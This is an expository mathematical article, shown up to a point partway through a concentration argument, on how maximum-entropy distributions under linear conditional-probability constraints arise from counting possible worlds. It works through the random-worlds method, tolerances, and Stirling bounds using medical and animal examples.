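# Maximum-entropy distributions under linear probability constraints, and how they arise from counting possible worlds

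## The result and the ideas it needs

A maximum-entropy distribution is the most evenly spread probability distribution that agrees with a given set of facts. Statisticians, physicists and designers of reasoning systems use it when they know some probabilities but too few to work out the rest. Another method is to list every possible state of a population that agrees with the facts, give each state equal weight, and count. For a wide class of facts, the two methods give the same probabilities when the population is large.

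A medical example shows the difficulty that both procedures address. In *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, Grove, Halpern and Koller (1994) imagine a doctor who knows that everyone with hepatitis has jaundice and that 80% of people with jaundice have hepatitis. The doctor must decide whether to give antibiotics to a patient, Eric, and standard decision theory requires a probability for each event that matters to the choice. If Eric has jaundice, 0.8 is the obvious probability that he has hepatitis. If nobody has examined Eric yet, the doctor also needs to know how common jaundice is, which the two facts don't determine.

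A cautious reasoner could report the range of values that a probability takes across all the distributions fitting the facts. Nils Nilsson, who proposed a probabilistic logic in 1986, considered such ranges, but they are usually uninformative, as Grove and colleagues remark. For the share of people with jaundice, the range is 0 to 1, so the doctor learns nothing from it. Nilsson also suggested keeping only the distribution of greatest entropy.

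### Kinds, worlds and proportions

The theory starts from yes/no properties of single individuals, such as "has jaundice", which logicians call unary predicates. "Was infected by" is not one, because it relates two people. With $k$ properties there are $K = 2^k$ complete combinations of yes and no, each called a *kind* (many papers say "atom"). Hepatitis and jaundice together give four kinds: both, hepatitis alone, jaundice alone, and neither. Every individual belongs to exactly one kind.

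A *world* assigns a kind to each of $N$ individuals, numbered 1 to $N$, and specifies which individual each constant (a proper name such as "Eric") refers to. Suppose that jaundice is the only property, "Eric" is the only constant, and the population has four members. Each member either has jaundice or lacks it, which gives $2^4 = 16$ assignments, and "Eric" can refer to any of the four, so there are $16 \times 4 = 64$ worlds.

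Adding a property that the information doesn't cover, such as eye colour, leaves every share of worlds unchanged, because it multiplies the number of worlds by the same factor whichever statement they satisfy.

The *proportion vector* of a world, $u = (u_1, \ldots, u_K)$, lists the share of its individuals in each kind. It doesn't record which individuals belong to which kind. In the four-person case, the world where persons 1 and 3 have jaundice and the world where persons 2 and 4 have it both have the vector (1/2, 1/2). Six of the 16 worlds have this vector, while only one has (1, 0). The theorem depends on such differences in how many worlds share a vector.

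The entries of a proportion vector are never negative and they add up to one, so the vector is also a probability distribution over the kinds: $u_i$ is the chance that an individual drawn at random belongs to kind $i$. A fact about percentages in a population therefore doubles as a fact about probabilities. The probability of a property $C$ is the sum of the entries for the kinds that have $C$, and the conditional probability of $B$ given $C$ is

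$$\Pr(B \mid C) = \frac{\Pr(B \text{ and } C)}{\Pr(C)}.$$

In a ward of ten patients, five have jaundice, and four of those five have hepatitis. The probability of hepatitis given jaundice is therefore 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

### Degrees of belief

A *degree of belief* is the probability a reasoner gives to a statement, here often one about a named individual. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) explains how it differs from a percentage. The statement "80% of people with jaundice have hepatitis" is true in some worlds and false in others, but a degree of belief is neither true nor false in any single world because it depends on all the worlds and the weight of each.

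The *random-worlds method* gives every world the same weight, following the principle of indifference, by which a reasoner should treat worlds alike if the available information does not favour one over another. The method then discards the worlds that contradict the information. The degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which the statement holds.

If the reasoner in the four-person example learns only that at least half of the four have jaundice, eleven assignments fit: six with two jaundiced people, four with three, and one with four. In each assignment, "Eric" can refer to any of the four people, so 44 worlds remain. Eric has jaundice in 6 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 28 of them, so the degree of belief that he has jaundice is 28/44, about 0.64. With 100 people the same information gives about 0.54, and with 10,000 about 0.504. The figure keeps falling towards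 one half because worlds with nearly equal numbers of jaundiced and healthy people make up a growing share of those that remain.

A reasoner seldom knows $N$ exactly but often knows that it is large, so the method takes the limit as $N$ grows. It also allows each stated value a small *tolerance* $\tau$, because an exact percentage would restrict the possible counts. If exactly 80% of jaundiced people have hepatitis, the number of jaundiced people must be a multiple of five, which nobody who quotes the figure means to assert. Different statements may have different tolerances, since some measurements are better than others. First $N$ goes to infinity with the tolerances held fixed, and then the tolerances shrink to zero. Reversing the order would remove the tolerances while the population was still finite, so the number of jaundiced people would again have to be a multiple of five.

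This requires that some worlds fit the information. Grove and colleagues call information *eventually consistent* if at least one world fits it for all small enough tolerances and all large enough $N$. "There are exactly seven individuals" is not eventually consistent. Information about unary properties is eventually consistent if at least one population, whatever its size, satisfies every statement exactly.

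### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution $u$ over the kinds is

$$H(u) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i \ln u_i,$$

with natural logarithms and with $0 \ln 0$ counted as 0. For two kinds, the distribution (1, 0) has entropy 0, (0.9, 0.1) has about 0.33, and (0.5, 0.5) has $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the highest value that two kinds allow. Entropy rises as the probability spreads out.

The distributions that satisfy a given set of facts about probabilities form the *solution set*, which usually has many members. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the reasoner adopts the member with the largest entropy, written $\mu^*$. With no facts, $\mu^*$ gives every kind the same probability. If there are three kinds and the only fact is that the first has probability 0.5, the other two get equal shares of the rest, so $\mu^*$ is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Its entropy is 1.04, whereas that of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is 0.94. The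 usual argument for the principle, from information theory, is that $\mu^*$ in one sense adds the least information beyond the facts.

### Jaundice and hepatitis

The doctor's two facts can now go into this form. Since everyone with hepatitis has jaundice, the kind "hepatitis without jaundice" has probability zero, and three possible kinds remain: jaundice with hepatitis, jaundice without hepatitis, and neither. Write $j$ for the share of people with jaundice. The second fact divides that share 80 to 20, so every distribution in the solution set has the form

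$$(0.8j,\; 0.2j,\; 1 - j).$$

Any $j$ above zero and up to one agrees with what the doctor knows. Three of the candidates look like this:

| Share with jaundice | Jaundice with hepatitis | Jaundice without hepatitis | Neither | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

A population that is 90% jaundiced has much higher entropy than one that is 10% jaundiced, because jaundiced people are divided into two kinds, those with hepatitis and those without, while everyone else is counted as one kind. Entropy would be highest if all three kinds were equally probable, but then only half of the jaundiced people would have hepatitis, which contradicts the second fact. We therefore still need to find the share of jaundiced people that maximizes entropy given that fact.

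The question is much easier if Eric has jaundice. Every candidate gives hepatitis a probability of 0.8 among people with jaundice, so the random-worlds method yields a belief of 0.8 that he has the disease. Philosophers call this *direct inference*. The known proportion in a group becomes the degree of belief about a member when the reasoner knows nothing else relevant about that member. Grove and colleagues add to their example that Eric is a child, which does not change the 0.8, and that 25% of patients have blue eyes. The belief that Eric has both hepatitis and blue eyes is then $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$, since no information connects the two properties. Entropy is needed when direct inference cannot settle the answer. If nobody has examined Eric, the belief that he has hepatitis is $0.8j$, and the facts do not give the value of $j$.

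### The theorem

The theorem applies when the information consists of statements that each give a conditional probability, as a number or an interval, and that can all be true together. Exactly one distribution $\mu^*$ then has the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the statements, which follows from the shape of the solution set. If all the reasoner knows about a named individual is that the individual is $C$, and $\mu^*(C) > 0$, then the share of fitting worlds in which the individual is also $B$ tends to $\mu^*(B \mid C)$.

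In symbols, let $\Lambda$ be the conjunction of constraints of the form $\Pr(B \mid C) = r$ or $\Pr(B \mid C) \in [r_1, r_2]$, for various $B$ and $C$ built from the $k$ properties. Let $c$ be a constant that $\Lambda$ does not mention, and let $\#_N^{\tau}(\ldots)$ stand for the number of worlds with $N$ individuals that satisfy the statements in the brackets to within the tolerances. Then for every $B$ and $C$ with $\mu^*(C) > 0$,

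$$\lim_{\tau \to 0}\ \lim_{N \to \infty}\ \frac{\#_N^{\tau}\big(B(c),\, C(c),\, \Lambda\big)}{\#_N^{\tau}\big(C(c),\, \Lambda\big)} \;=\; \mu^*(B \mid C).$$

This is Theorem 4.14 of Grove and colleagues, with simplified notation. Their definition of the left-hand side is slightly more careful, because at a fixed tolerance the share of worlds could keep oscillating within a narrow band as $N$ grows. They track the upper and lower edges of the band and require both to approach the same value as the tolerances vanish.

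The constraints must be consistent, which they would not be if the doctor also believed that 90% of people have hepatitis. Hepatitis affects 80% of the jaundiced and nobody else, so it affects at most 80% of everyone. The requirement that $\mu^*(C)$ be above zero prevents division by zero on the right-hand side. For a question without a condition, $C$ can be a property that everybody has, and the limit is then $\mu^*(B)$. The degree of belief that an unexamined Eric has jaundice is therefore the value of $j$ that maximizes the entropy.

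Bacchus and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple example. In a population of animals, 10% are birds, and 20% of the birds are black. The question is how strongly a reasoner should believe that Clyde, an arbitrary animal, is black. The facts give a share of 0.02 for black birds and 0.08 for other birds. They don't specify the colour of the remaining 90%, so the maximum-entropy distribution splits those animals evenly, 0.45 black and 0.45 not. The belief that Clyde is black is therefore 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47. Assuming that colour and being a bird are independent would instead give 0.2, which is also consistent with the facts. Almost all of the 0.47 comes from splitting the non-birds evenly, without any data on their colour.

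### Two places where entropy appears

The theorem goes beyond the fact that a uniform distribution over a finite set has the greatest possible entropy. It is easy to misread as only that, because the random-worlds method puts a uniform distribution on the fitting worlds. Bacchus and colleagues call this a "degenerate application" of maximum entropy and set it aside. The same fact holds for any finite list of equally weighted items, and by itself it does not determine how common jaundice is.

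The theorem uses the entropy of a distribution over kinds. With two properties and 1,000 people, there are $4^{1000}$ possible worlds, each assigning a kind to every person, but only four kinds, whatever the size of the population. The worlds are assumed to have equal weights, while the constraints determine the weights of the kinds, which usually differ. In the example of Clyde and the other animals, they are 0.02, 0.08, 0.45 and 0.45.

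*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the terms of physics, where a microstate, a fully specified arrangement of a system, corresponds to a world. It treats finding the proportions that the most microstates share as conceptually distinct from using maximum entropy as a rule of inference, though both lead to the same optimisation problem when the microstates have equal weight. *Concentration*, a name that Grove and colleagues take from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, connects the two. As $N$ grows, almost all the worlds that fit the constraints have proportion vectors close to those of greatest entropy.

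### Who proved it

The modern versions come from research on reasoning under uncertainty. In *On the applicability of maximum entropy to inexact reasoning* (1989), Paris and Vencovská showed that maximum entropy arises naturally under a certain interpretation of belief. They considered information that gives approximate values for probabilities and conditional probabilities but names no individuals, and they already saw that the argument needs a formal notion of approximation. Shastri obtained a result of nearly the same scope in *Default Reasoning in Semantic Networks* (1989), while studying how members of a category inherit its typical properties.

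Grove, Halpern and Koller (1992), in a conference paper also titled *Random worlds and maximum entropy*, set the question in a much richer logical language, and their 1994 article treats it in full. In that article, the theorem above is an easy corollary of a more general result, which also covers some nonlinear constraints, such as the statement that two properties are approximately independent. The general result still requires the information to concern only unary predicates and named individuals.

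The link between maximum entropy and counting worlds predates these researchers' work. Grove and colleagues call their theorem "essentially a very old one" and trace the connection to the thermodynamics of Maxwell and Gibbs. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) credits Boltzmann with deriving the entropy formula from a count of arrangements in 1877.

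## Writing conditional probabilities as linear constraints

The doctor's information comes as conditional probabilities, and a conditional probability is a ratio. In $\Pr(B \mid C) = r$, the unknown probabilities of the kinds appear both above and below the division line. Multiplying both sides by $\Pr(C)$ removes the division:

$$\frac{\Pr(B \text{ and } C)}{\Pr(C)} = r \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Pr(B \text{ and } C) = r\,\Pr(C).$$

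The second equation is a *linear constraint*, a condition in which the probabilities of kinds are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together. If we move everything to one side, each kind gets a coefficient. Ochoa Luna, de Campos and Cozman write these as a row in *Independence in Relational Languages with Finite Domains*: $1 - r$ for a kind with both $B$ and $C$, $-r$ for a kind with $C$ but not $B$, and 0 for the rest. The probabilities, weighted by these coefficients, must sum to zero. With $r = 0.8$ the coefficients are 0.2 and −0.8, so there must be four jaundiced people with hepatitis for every one without.

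An interval works the same way, except that it gives two inequalities:

$$r_1 \Pr(C) \;\le\; \Pr(B \text{ and } C) \;\le\; r_2 \Pr(C).$$

*Probabilistic Deduction with Conditional Constraints over Basic Events* (Lukasiewicz, 2011) defines conditional constraints in this form. In its opening example, all ostriches are birds, an animal called Tweety is a bird with probability above 0.90, and Tweety is an ostrich with probability above 0.80 given that it is a bird. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a lower bound of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 on the probability that Tweety is an ostrich, while the upper bound stays at 1.

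Linear constraints can also express other kinds of statement. *Probabilistic Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCP* (2016) allows any constraint that requires a weighted sum of probabilities, plus a constant, to be at least zero. For example, a constraint can require the probability that a bird cannot fly to be at most a quarter of the probability that it can. Nilsson's probabilistic logic had to be extended before an expert could enter conditional probabilities. Kane (1989) proposed such an extension in *Maximum Entropy in Nilsson's Probabilistic Logic*, along with an algorithm for finding the maximum-entropy distribution.

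### The jaundice constraints as a region

Let $u_1, u_2, u_3, u_4$ be the probabilities of the four kinds: hepatitis with jaundice, hepatitis alone, jaundice alone, and neither. "Everyone with hepatitis has jaundice" means that jaundice has probability 1 given hepatitis. Multiplied out, this is $u_1 = u_1 + u_2$, so $u_2 = 0$. The full list of constraints is

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 &= 1, \qquad u_i \ge 0,\\
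u_2 &= 0,\\
u_1 &= 0.8\,(u_1 + u_3).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line simplifies to $u_1 = 4u_3$.

The first line alone describes the *probability simplex*, the set of all distributions over the four kinds. This set is a tetrahedron, and at each corner one of the kinds has probability 1. The condition $u_2 = 0$ restricts us to the triangular face opposite the "hepatitis alone" corner. Adding the condition $u_1 = 4u_3$ leaves the solution set, a line segment across that triangle from the "neither" corner to the point (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) on the opposite edge. The position along the segment is the share $j$ of people with jaundice.

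If the doctor knew only that between 75% and 85% of jaundiced people have hepatitis, the segment would widen into a thin triangle. Its tip would stay at the "neither" corner, because the allowed range for $u_1$ shrinks along with the number of jaundiced people.

Linear constraints leave a region with flat sides, because an equation keeps a flat slice of the simplex and an inequality keeps everything on one side of such a slice. Cozman (2008), in *A Few Notes on Sets of Probability Distributions*, draws a case with three possible states, where the simplex is a triangle and upper and lower bounds on four quantities leave a polygon inside it. The polygon is *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. The jaundice segment is convex too. Mixing equal parts of the distribution with 10% jaundiced and the one with 90% gives the one with 50%, and 80% of the jaundiced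 still have hepatitis. Convexity will guarantee a single distribution of greatest entropy.

The region is harder to picture with more properties. Grove and colleagues work out the version in which 25% of patients also have blue eyes, which gives eight kinds of patient. Two kinds have probability zero, and the constraints on the other six leave a three-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each further property doubles the number of unknowns, so using linear constraints can take a lot of computation. Lukasiewicz proves that finding the tightest range for a probability is NP-hard even when every constraint relates just two basic properties, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method that handles all cases.

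### When nobody meets the condition

Multiplying out adds an end point, $j = 0$, to the solution set that the original ratio excludes. At this "neither" corner, nobody has jaundice. The conditional probability of hepatitis given jaundice is then 0/0, which is undefined, but the multiplied-out equation becomes $0 = 0.8 \times 0$, which is true.

Grove and colleagues adopt the convention that if nobody satisfies the condition $C$, a constraint on $\Pr(B \mid C)$ holds whatever value it specifies. They take this convention from earlier work by Halpern and call it "one reasonable choice", but they do not much care what happens in such cases so long as the result is consistent and well defined. Lukasiewicz uses the same convention. The convention also agrees with ordinary logic, where "everyone with hepatitis has jaundice" is true in a population without hepatitis.

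The convention has a surprising effect on a pair of constraints that look contradictory, $\Pr(B \mid C) = 0.3$ and $\Pr(B \mid C) = 0.4$. Multiplied out, they are

$$\Pr(B \text{ and } C) = 0.3\,\Pr(C), \qquad \Pr(B \text{ and } C) = 0.4\,\Pr(C).$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $0.1\,\Pr(C) = 0$, so the pair is consistent, but only with distributions in which $C$ has probability zero. Any other constraint on $\Pr(B \mid C)$ then also follows, such as that it lies between 0.9 and 1.

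The theorem gives no value here for a belief conditional on $C$, since $\mu^*(B \mid C)$ would be 0/0. Counting worlds gives no value either. If the two tolerances add up to less than 0.1, no proportion can be close enough to both 0.3 and 0.4, so every world that fits the constraints has no members of $C$. Once we add that Eric belongs to $C$, no worlds remain, and the share of them in which he is also $B$ is 0/0. Beliefs that don't depend on $C$ still have values. For example, if $B$ and $C$ are the only properties, $\mu^*$ splits the probability evenly between "$B$ alone" and "neither", so the belief that an arbitrary individual is $B$ is one half.

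A doctor who reads 30% in one survey and 40% in another would suspect the surveys before concluding that the group is empty. In *Integrating Linear Arithmetic Constraints Into Conditional Maximum Entropy Reasoning*, Wilhelm uses a stricter rule under which a distribution satisfies a conditional constraint only if the condition has positive probability. The 0.3/0.4 pair is then inconsistent, so the reasoner learns that something is wrong. The drawback is that the solution set can lose part of its boundary, as the jaundice segment loses its end point at $j = 0$.

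Both rules give the same $\mu^*$ when the information is consistent under the stricter one. Raising a probability from zero to a tiny positive value increases entropy faster than the accompanying small changes to other probabilities can reduce it. The maximum-entropy distribution therefore gives $C$ positive probability whenever some distribution in the solution set does. The rules differ only when the information forces a group to be empty.

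A third approach treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. *Interpreting connexive principles in coherence-based probability logic* (2021) describes the coherence framework, in which $\Pr(B \mid C)$ has a proper value even when $\Pr(C) = 0$, provided that $C$ is logically possible. Giving the same conditional probability the values 0.3 and 0.4 would then be a contradiction. But a distribution over the kinds would no longer determine every conditional probability, so $\mu^*$ would not be enough to answer a question about an empty group. Lukasiewicz's *Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Logics between Model-Theoretic Probabilistic Logic and Probabilistic Logic under Coherence* develops systems of intermediate strength, partly to handle inconsistencies that come from conditioning on events of probability zero.

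### Why stated values need tolerances

So far the constraints have applied to probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Proportions in a finite world are ratios of whole numbers, so requiring exactly 80% would force the number of jaundiced people to be a multiple of five. With a more precise figure, such as exactly 81.37%, it would have to be a multiple of 10,000.

The exact 80% constraint requires the number of patients with jaundice to be a multiple of five, which includes zero. In a population of four, it therefore holds only in worlds where nobody has jaundice, and only because of the convention about empty groups. That convention doesn't help when an exact figure applies to the whole population. If exactly 25% of patients have blue eyes, no world fits unless $N$ is a multiple of four, and for every other $N$ the degree of belief is undefined.

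A tolerance avoids these problems with whole numbers. With $\tau = 0.01$, the share of jaundiced people who have hepatitis must lie between 79% and 81%, which is possible for any number of jaundiced people from 50 upwards. Grove and colleagues also favour a tolerance because a figure such as 80% almost certainly summarises a large pool of data, with measurement error and sampling variation, so it would be wrong to take it too literally.

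A universal statement needs no tolerance. "Everyone with hepatitis has jaundice" rules out any world with even one exception, whereas "Approximately 100% of people with hepatitis have jaundice" allows a few. Bacchus and colleagues use this weaker form to express rules of thumb such as "birds typically fly". Both forms give $u_2 = 0$ as the tolerance shrinks to zero, but they allow different worlds while the tolerance is positive.

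### Few penguins fly

Multiplying out a conditional probability before adding the tolerance gives a different constraint than adding the tolerance first. Grove and colleagues used the wrong order in their 1992 conference paper, and their 1994 article explains the mistake with an example about penguins.

Suppose we know that approximately 0% of penguins fly. If we multiply both sides of this constraint by the share of animals that are penguins, the right-hand side is still 0, and we get the weaker constraint "the share of animals that are flying penguins is approximately 0". In a population of a million animals with 5,000 penguins and a tolerance of 0.01, the weaker constraint allows up to 10,000 flying penguins, so all 5,000 may fly. The original constraint allows at most 1% of the penguins to fly, which is 50.

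The remedy is to write down the tolerance before multiplying, so that the multiplication applies to it too. If $\Pr(B \mid C)$ must lie within $\tau$ of $r$, then

$$\big|\Pr(B \text{ and } C) - r\,\Pr(C)\big| \;\le\; \tau\,\Pr(C).$$

The faulty version has $\tau$ alone on the right. This doubles the permitted error for a group that makes up half the population, and multiplies it by 200 for the penguins, which make up one animal in 200. Bacchus and colleagues also assume in the example that penguins are rare. If the tolerances are equal, the faulty version of the flying constraint is then redundant, because flying penguins can never outnumber penguins.

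The correct version is still linear, because at a fixed tolerance it is an interval constraint with limits $r - \tau$ and $r + \tau$. For jaundice with $\tau = 0.05$, it gives the thin triangle for 75% to 85%, which narrows to the original segment as $\tau$ shrinks. The faulty version gives a strip of constant width around the segment, which covers the whole area near the "neither" corner. If 6% of people have jaundice, the faulty version allows any number of them to have hepatitis, from none to all. Both regions shrink to the same segment and $\mu^*$ makes jaundice common, so the error would not change the limiting answer for jaundice. It can matter for a group whose share of the population tends to zero.

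### Constraints that are not linear

Independence is the most important exception. Two properties, such as being a bird and being yellow, are independent if

$$\Pr(\text{bird and yellow}) = \Pr(\text{bird}) \times \Pr(\text{yellow}).$$

Independence is not a linear constraint, because the right-hand side of $P(\text{yellow and bird}) = P(\text{yellow})\,P(\text{bird})$ multiplies one unknown by another. With $u_1$ to $u_4$ now standing for the proportions of yellow birds, other birds, other yellow animals and the rest, the condition reduces to $u_1 u_4 = u_2 u_3$, which describes a curved surface inside the tetrahedron. A mixture of two populations on this surface can lie off it. For example, the two properties count as independent in a population made up entirely of yellow birds, where both sides of the original equation equal 1, and in a population with no birds and nothing yellow, where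 both sides equal 0. An equal mixture of the two populations gives 1/2 on the left and 1/4 on the right.

As Ochoa Luna and colleagues point out, adding independence relations therefore makes the whole problem nonlinear. An independence constraint is still linear if one of the two probabilities being multiplied is already known. For example, if 20% of animals are yellow, then being yellow is independent of being a bird when the share of animals that are yellow birds is 0.2 times the share that are birds. The maximum-entropy distribution can also make two properties independent without any such constraint, as it does with hepatitis and blue eyes.

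Comparisons between different groups raise the same difficulty. "Hepatitis is more common among smokers than among non-smokers" compares two ratios with different denominators, and multiplying through by both denominators leaves products of unknowns. The comparison between birds that can and cannot fly avoids this because both probabilities concern the same group and so have the same denominator.

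"Either this or that" constraints fail in another way. Grove and colleagues use the example of a property $P$ whose probability is either at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Each half is linear, but together they allow two separate ranges of values. The values 0.2 and 0.8 are both allowed, while their average, 0.5, is not. Two distributions, (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), tie for the greatest entropy, and the limiting degree of belief in $P$ does not exist. This problem arises only when "or" joins two whole constraints. An "or" inside a single probability still gives a linear constraint, since "60% of patients have jaundice or a fever" means that the probabilities of the kinds of patient with at least one of the two add up to 0.6.

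## Counting the worlds that share the same proportions

The constraints determine which proportion vectors a world may have, but some of these vectors belong to far more worlds than others. To count the worlds with a given vector, we ignore names such as "Eric" at first, so that a world just assigns a kind to each of the $N$ individuals.

Suppose that $N_1$ individuals are to belong to the first kind, $N_2$ to the second, and so on up to $N_K$. Line up all $N$ individuals, put the first $N_1$ in kind 1, the next $N_2$ in kind 2, and continue to the end of the line. There are $N!$ possible orders. Reordering the people within one block doesn't change who belongs to which kind, so each assignment comes up $N_1! \times N_2! \times \cdots \times N_K!$ times. The number of different assignments is therefore

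$$\frac{N!}{N_1!\, N_2! \cdots N_K!}.$$

Five people can be divided among three kinds with counts of 3, 1 and 1 in 120/6 = 20 ways. *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* (Oikonomou and Grünwald, 2015) treats the individuals as balls and the kinds as bins. Five balls can go into three bins in $3^5 = 243$ ways, which produce 21 distinct proportion vectors. The six most even vectors are the three arrangements of the counts 2, 2, 1, with 30 assignments each, and the three arrangements of 3, 1, 1, with 20 each. Together they account for 150 of the 243 assignments, or 62%.

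### The jaundice example by hand

In a population of ten that satisfies the doctor's two facts exactly, the number of jaundiced people is 0, 5 or 10. We can build each world by choosing who has jaundice, then choosing which fifth of those people don't have hepatitis. Multiplying the number of choices at each step gives the number of worlds.

| Population | Jaundiced | Choices of who has jaundice | Choices of who among them lacks hepatitis | Worlds |
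|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 5 | 1,260 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 15,504 | 5 | 77,520 |
| 20 | 10 | 184,756 | 45 | 8,314,020 |
| 20 | 15 | 15,504 | 455 | 7,054,320 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 4,845 | 4,845 |

The general formula gives the same figures. When five of the ten people have jaundice, 4 have both conditions, 1 has jaundice alone and 5 have neither, so there are $10!/(4!\,1!\,5!) = 1{,}260$ worlds.

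The number of ways to choose who has jaundice is largest when half the population has it, but the number of ways to choose which of them lack hepatitis keeps rising with the number of jaundiced people. In the population of 20, there are as many ways to pick 15 jaundiced people as to pick 5, but there are 91 times as many worlds with 15 because there are 91 times as many ways to choose which of them lack hepatitis. The number of worlds is therefore largest when more than half the people have jaundice.

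In the population of 20, worlds with 10 or 15 jaundiced people make up 99.5% of all those that fit. The most common share lies between one half and three quarters, but a population of 20 is too small to show it. In a population of 25, 15 people (60%) can have jaundice. There are 3,268,760 × 455 = 1,487,285,800 such worlds, or 79% of the total for that population.

These counts use exact proportions, but a tolerance of 0.01 would leave every figure in the table unchanged, because in populations of 10 and 20 the only possible hepatitis share among jaundiced people between 79% and 81% is exactly 80%.

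### From factorials to entropy

Stirling's approximation replaces a factorial with powers, which are easier to compare:

$$m! \approx \sqrt{2\pi m}\; m^m e^{-m}.$$

Grove and colleagues need only a cruder version that is valid for every $m \ge 1$. There are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

$$L\, m^m e^{-m} \;\le\; m! \;\le\; U m\, m^m e^{-m}.$$

The values $L = 1$ and $U = e$ work. For $m = 10$, they place $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ between about 454,000 and 12.3 million.

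We can start with the part that both bounds share, $m^m e^{-m}$, and put it in place of each factorial in the count:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{N!}{N_1! \cdots N_K!} \;&\approx\; \frac{N^N e^{-N}}{\prod_i N_i^{N_i} e^{-N_i}} \\
&=\; \frac{N^N}{\prod_i N_i^{N_i}} && \text{since the } N_i \text{ add up to } N\\
&=\; \prod_i \left(\frac{N}{N_i}\right)^{N_i} && \text{splitting } N^N \text{ into } \textstyle\prod_i N^{N_i}\\
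&=\; \prod_i e^{-N u_i \ln u_i} && \text{since } N_i = N u_i\\
&=\; e^{N H(u)}.
\end{aligned}$$

A kind with no members contributes a factor of 1 throughout.

It remains to put back the factors that we left out. The true numerator is at most $UN$ times the one used here, and each of the $K$ factorials in the denominator is at least $L$ times its replacement. For the lower bound, the numerator is at least $L$ times its replacement, and each factorial below is at most $UN$ times its replacement, because no $N_i$ exceeds $N$. So

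$$\frac{L}{U^K N^K}\, e^{N H(u)} \;\le\; \frac{N!}{N_1! \cdots N_K!} \;\le\; \frac{U N}{L^K}\, e^{N H(u)}.$$

The number of kinds $K$ is fixed, so the factors in front of $e^{NH(u)}$ involve only fixed powers of $N$.

For 20 people with 10 jaundiced, $e^{NH(u)}$ is 156,250,000, almost 19 times the true count of 8,314,020. For 15 jaundiced, it is about 139,400,000, almost 20 times the true count. The estimates are far too large, but by nearly the same factor, so they still rank the two cases correctly. Oikonomou and Grünwald use a sharper approximation that keeps the square roots in Stirling's formula. If $\mu$ is the number of kinds that have members, they divide $e^{NH(u)}$ by

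$$(2\pi N)^{(\mu-1)/2}\sqrt{u_1 \cdots u_\mu},$$

where the product runs over those kinds. The result is an upper bound, and multiplying it by $e^{-\mu/12}$ gives a lower bound. For the case with 10 jaundiced people, the count must then lie between 6.8 and 8.8 million.

A proof in *Information Theory and Statistics*, a chapter of Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory, avoids factorials almost entirely. Imagine drawing the kind of each individual independently, with the shares in $u$ as the chances. Every assignment whose proportion vector is $u$ then has the same probability,

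$$\prod_i u_i^{N u_i} = e^{-N H(u)}.$$

The probabilities of these assignments add up to at most 1, so there are at most $e^{NH(u)}$ of them. For the lower bound, the chapter shows that $u$ is the most likely proportion vector in this draw. There are at most $(N+1)^K$ vectors, since each of the $K$ counts is a whole number from 0 to $N$. So $u$ has probability at least $1/(N+1)^K$, which means at least $e^{NH(u)}/(N+1)^K$ assignments share it.

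### Names and relations

So far we have counted only assignments of kinds, leaving out constants and relations such as "was infected by". Lemma 3.11 of Grove and colleagues covers them too. If at least one world of size $N$ fits the information and has the vector $u$, then

$$\frac{h(N)}{f(N)}\, e^{N H(u)} \;\le\; \#\text{worlds with vector } u \;\le\; h(N)\, g(N)\, e^{N H(u)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are polynomials in $N$. The function $h$ counts the ways to fill in the relations. None of the three depends on $u$.

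Each constant can refer to any of $N$ individuals, so $c$ constants multiply the number of assignments by at most $N^c$, a polynomial in $N$. In the population of ten with five jaundiced people, adding the name "Eric" turns 1,260 assignments into 12,600 worlds. If the doctor knows that Eric has jaundice, 6,300 worlds remain.

Information about constants can reduce the multiplier, but never below 1 for a vector that some fitting world has, because renumbering the individuals in that world produces a fitting world for every other assignment with the same vector. This argument requires at least one fitting world. If Eric has jaundice, for example, a vector in which nobody has jaundice has no fitting world, however high its entropy.

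Relations have a much larger effect on the totals. "Was infected by" can hold or fail for each of the $N^2$ ordered pairs of individuals (including each individual paired with itself), so there are $2^{N^2}$ ways to fill it in. For ten people that is about $10^{30}$, compared with about a million ways to assign the four kinds. As $N$ grows, this factor outgrows $e^{NH(u)}$, but it cancels when we compute shares, just as the factor for an unmentioned eye colour did. It is sure to cancel only if the information doesn't constrain the relation, because otherwise the number of ways to fill it in could depend on $u$.

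### Why a small difference in entropy is enough

A vector of high entropy has more worlds than any single vector of much lower entropy, but many vectors of lower entropy might together have more worlds still. They don't when $N$ is large, because there are too few vectors. The bound $(N+1)^K$ is generous. The exact number, as Csiszár and Shields (2004) state in a tutorial also titled *Information Theory and Statistics*, is

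$$\binom{N+K-1}{K-1}.$$

For four kinds and 1,000 individuals, this is about 168 million vectors, which share some $10^{602}$ assignments.

Suppose that the information allows a vector with entropy at least $H_1$, and consider all the allowed vectors whose entropy is at most some smaller value $H_2$. Each of these has at most $h(N)\,g(N)\,e^{N H_2}$ worlds, by the lemma, and there are at most $(N+1)^K$ of them. Comparing their total with the worlds of the single high-entropy vector gives

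$$\frac{\text{worlds with entropy at most } H_2}{\text{worlds of the high-entropy vector}} \;\le\; \frac{(N+1)^K f(N)\, g(N)}{e^{N(H_1 - H_2)}}.$$

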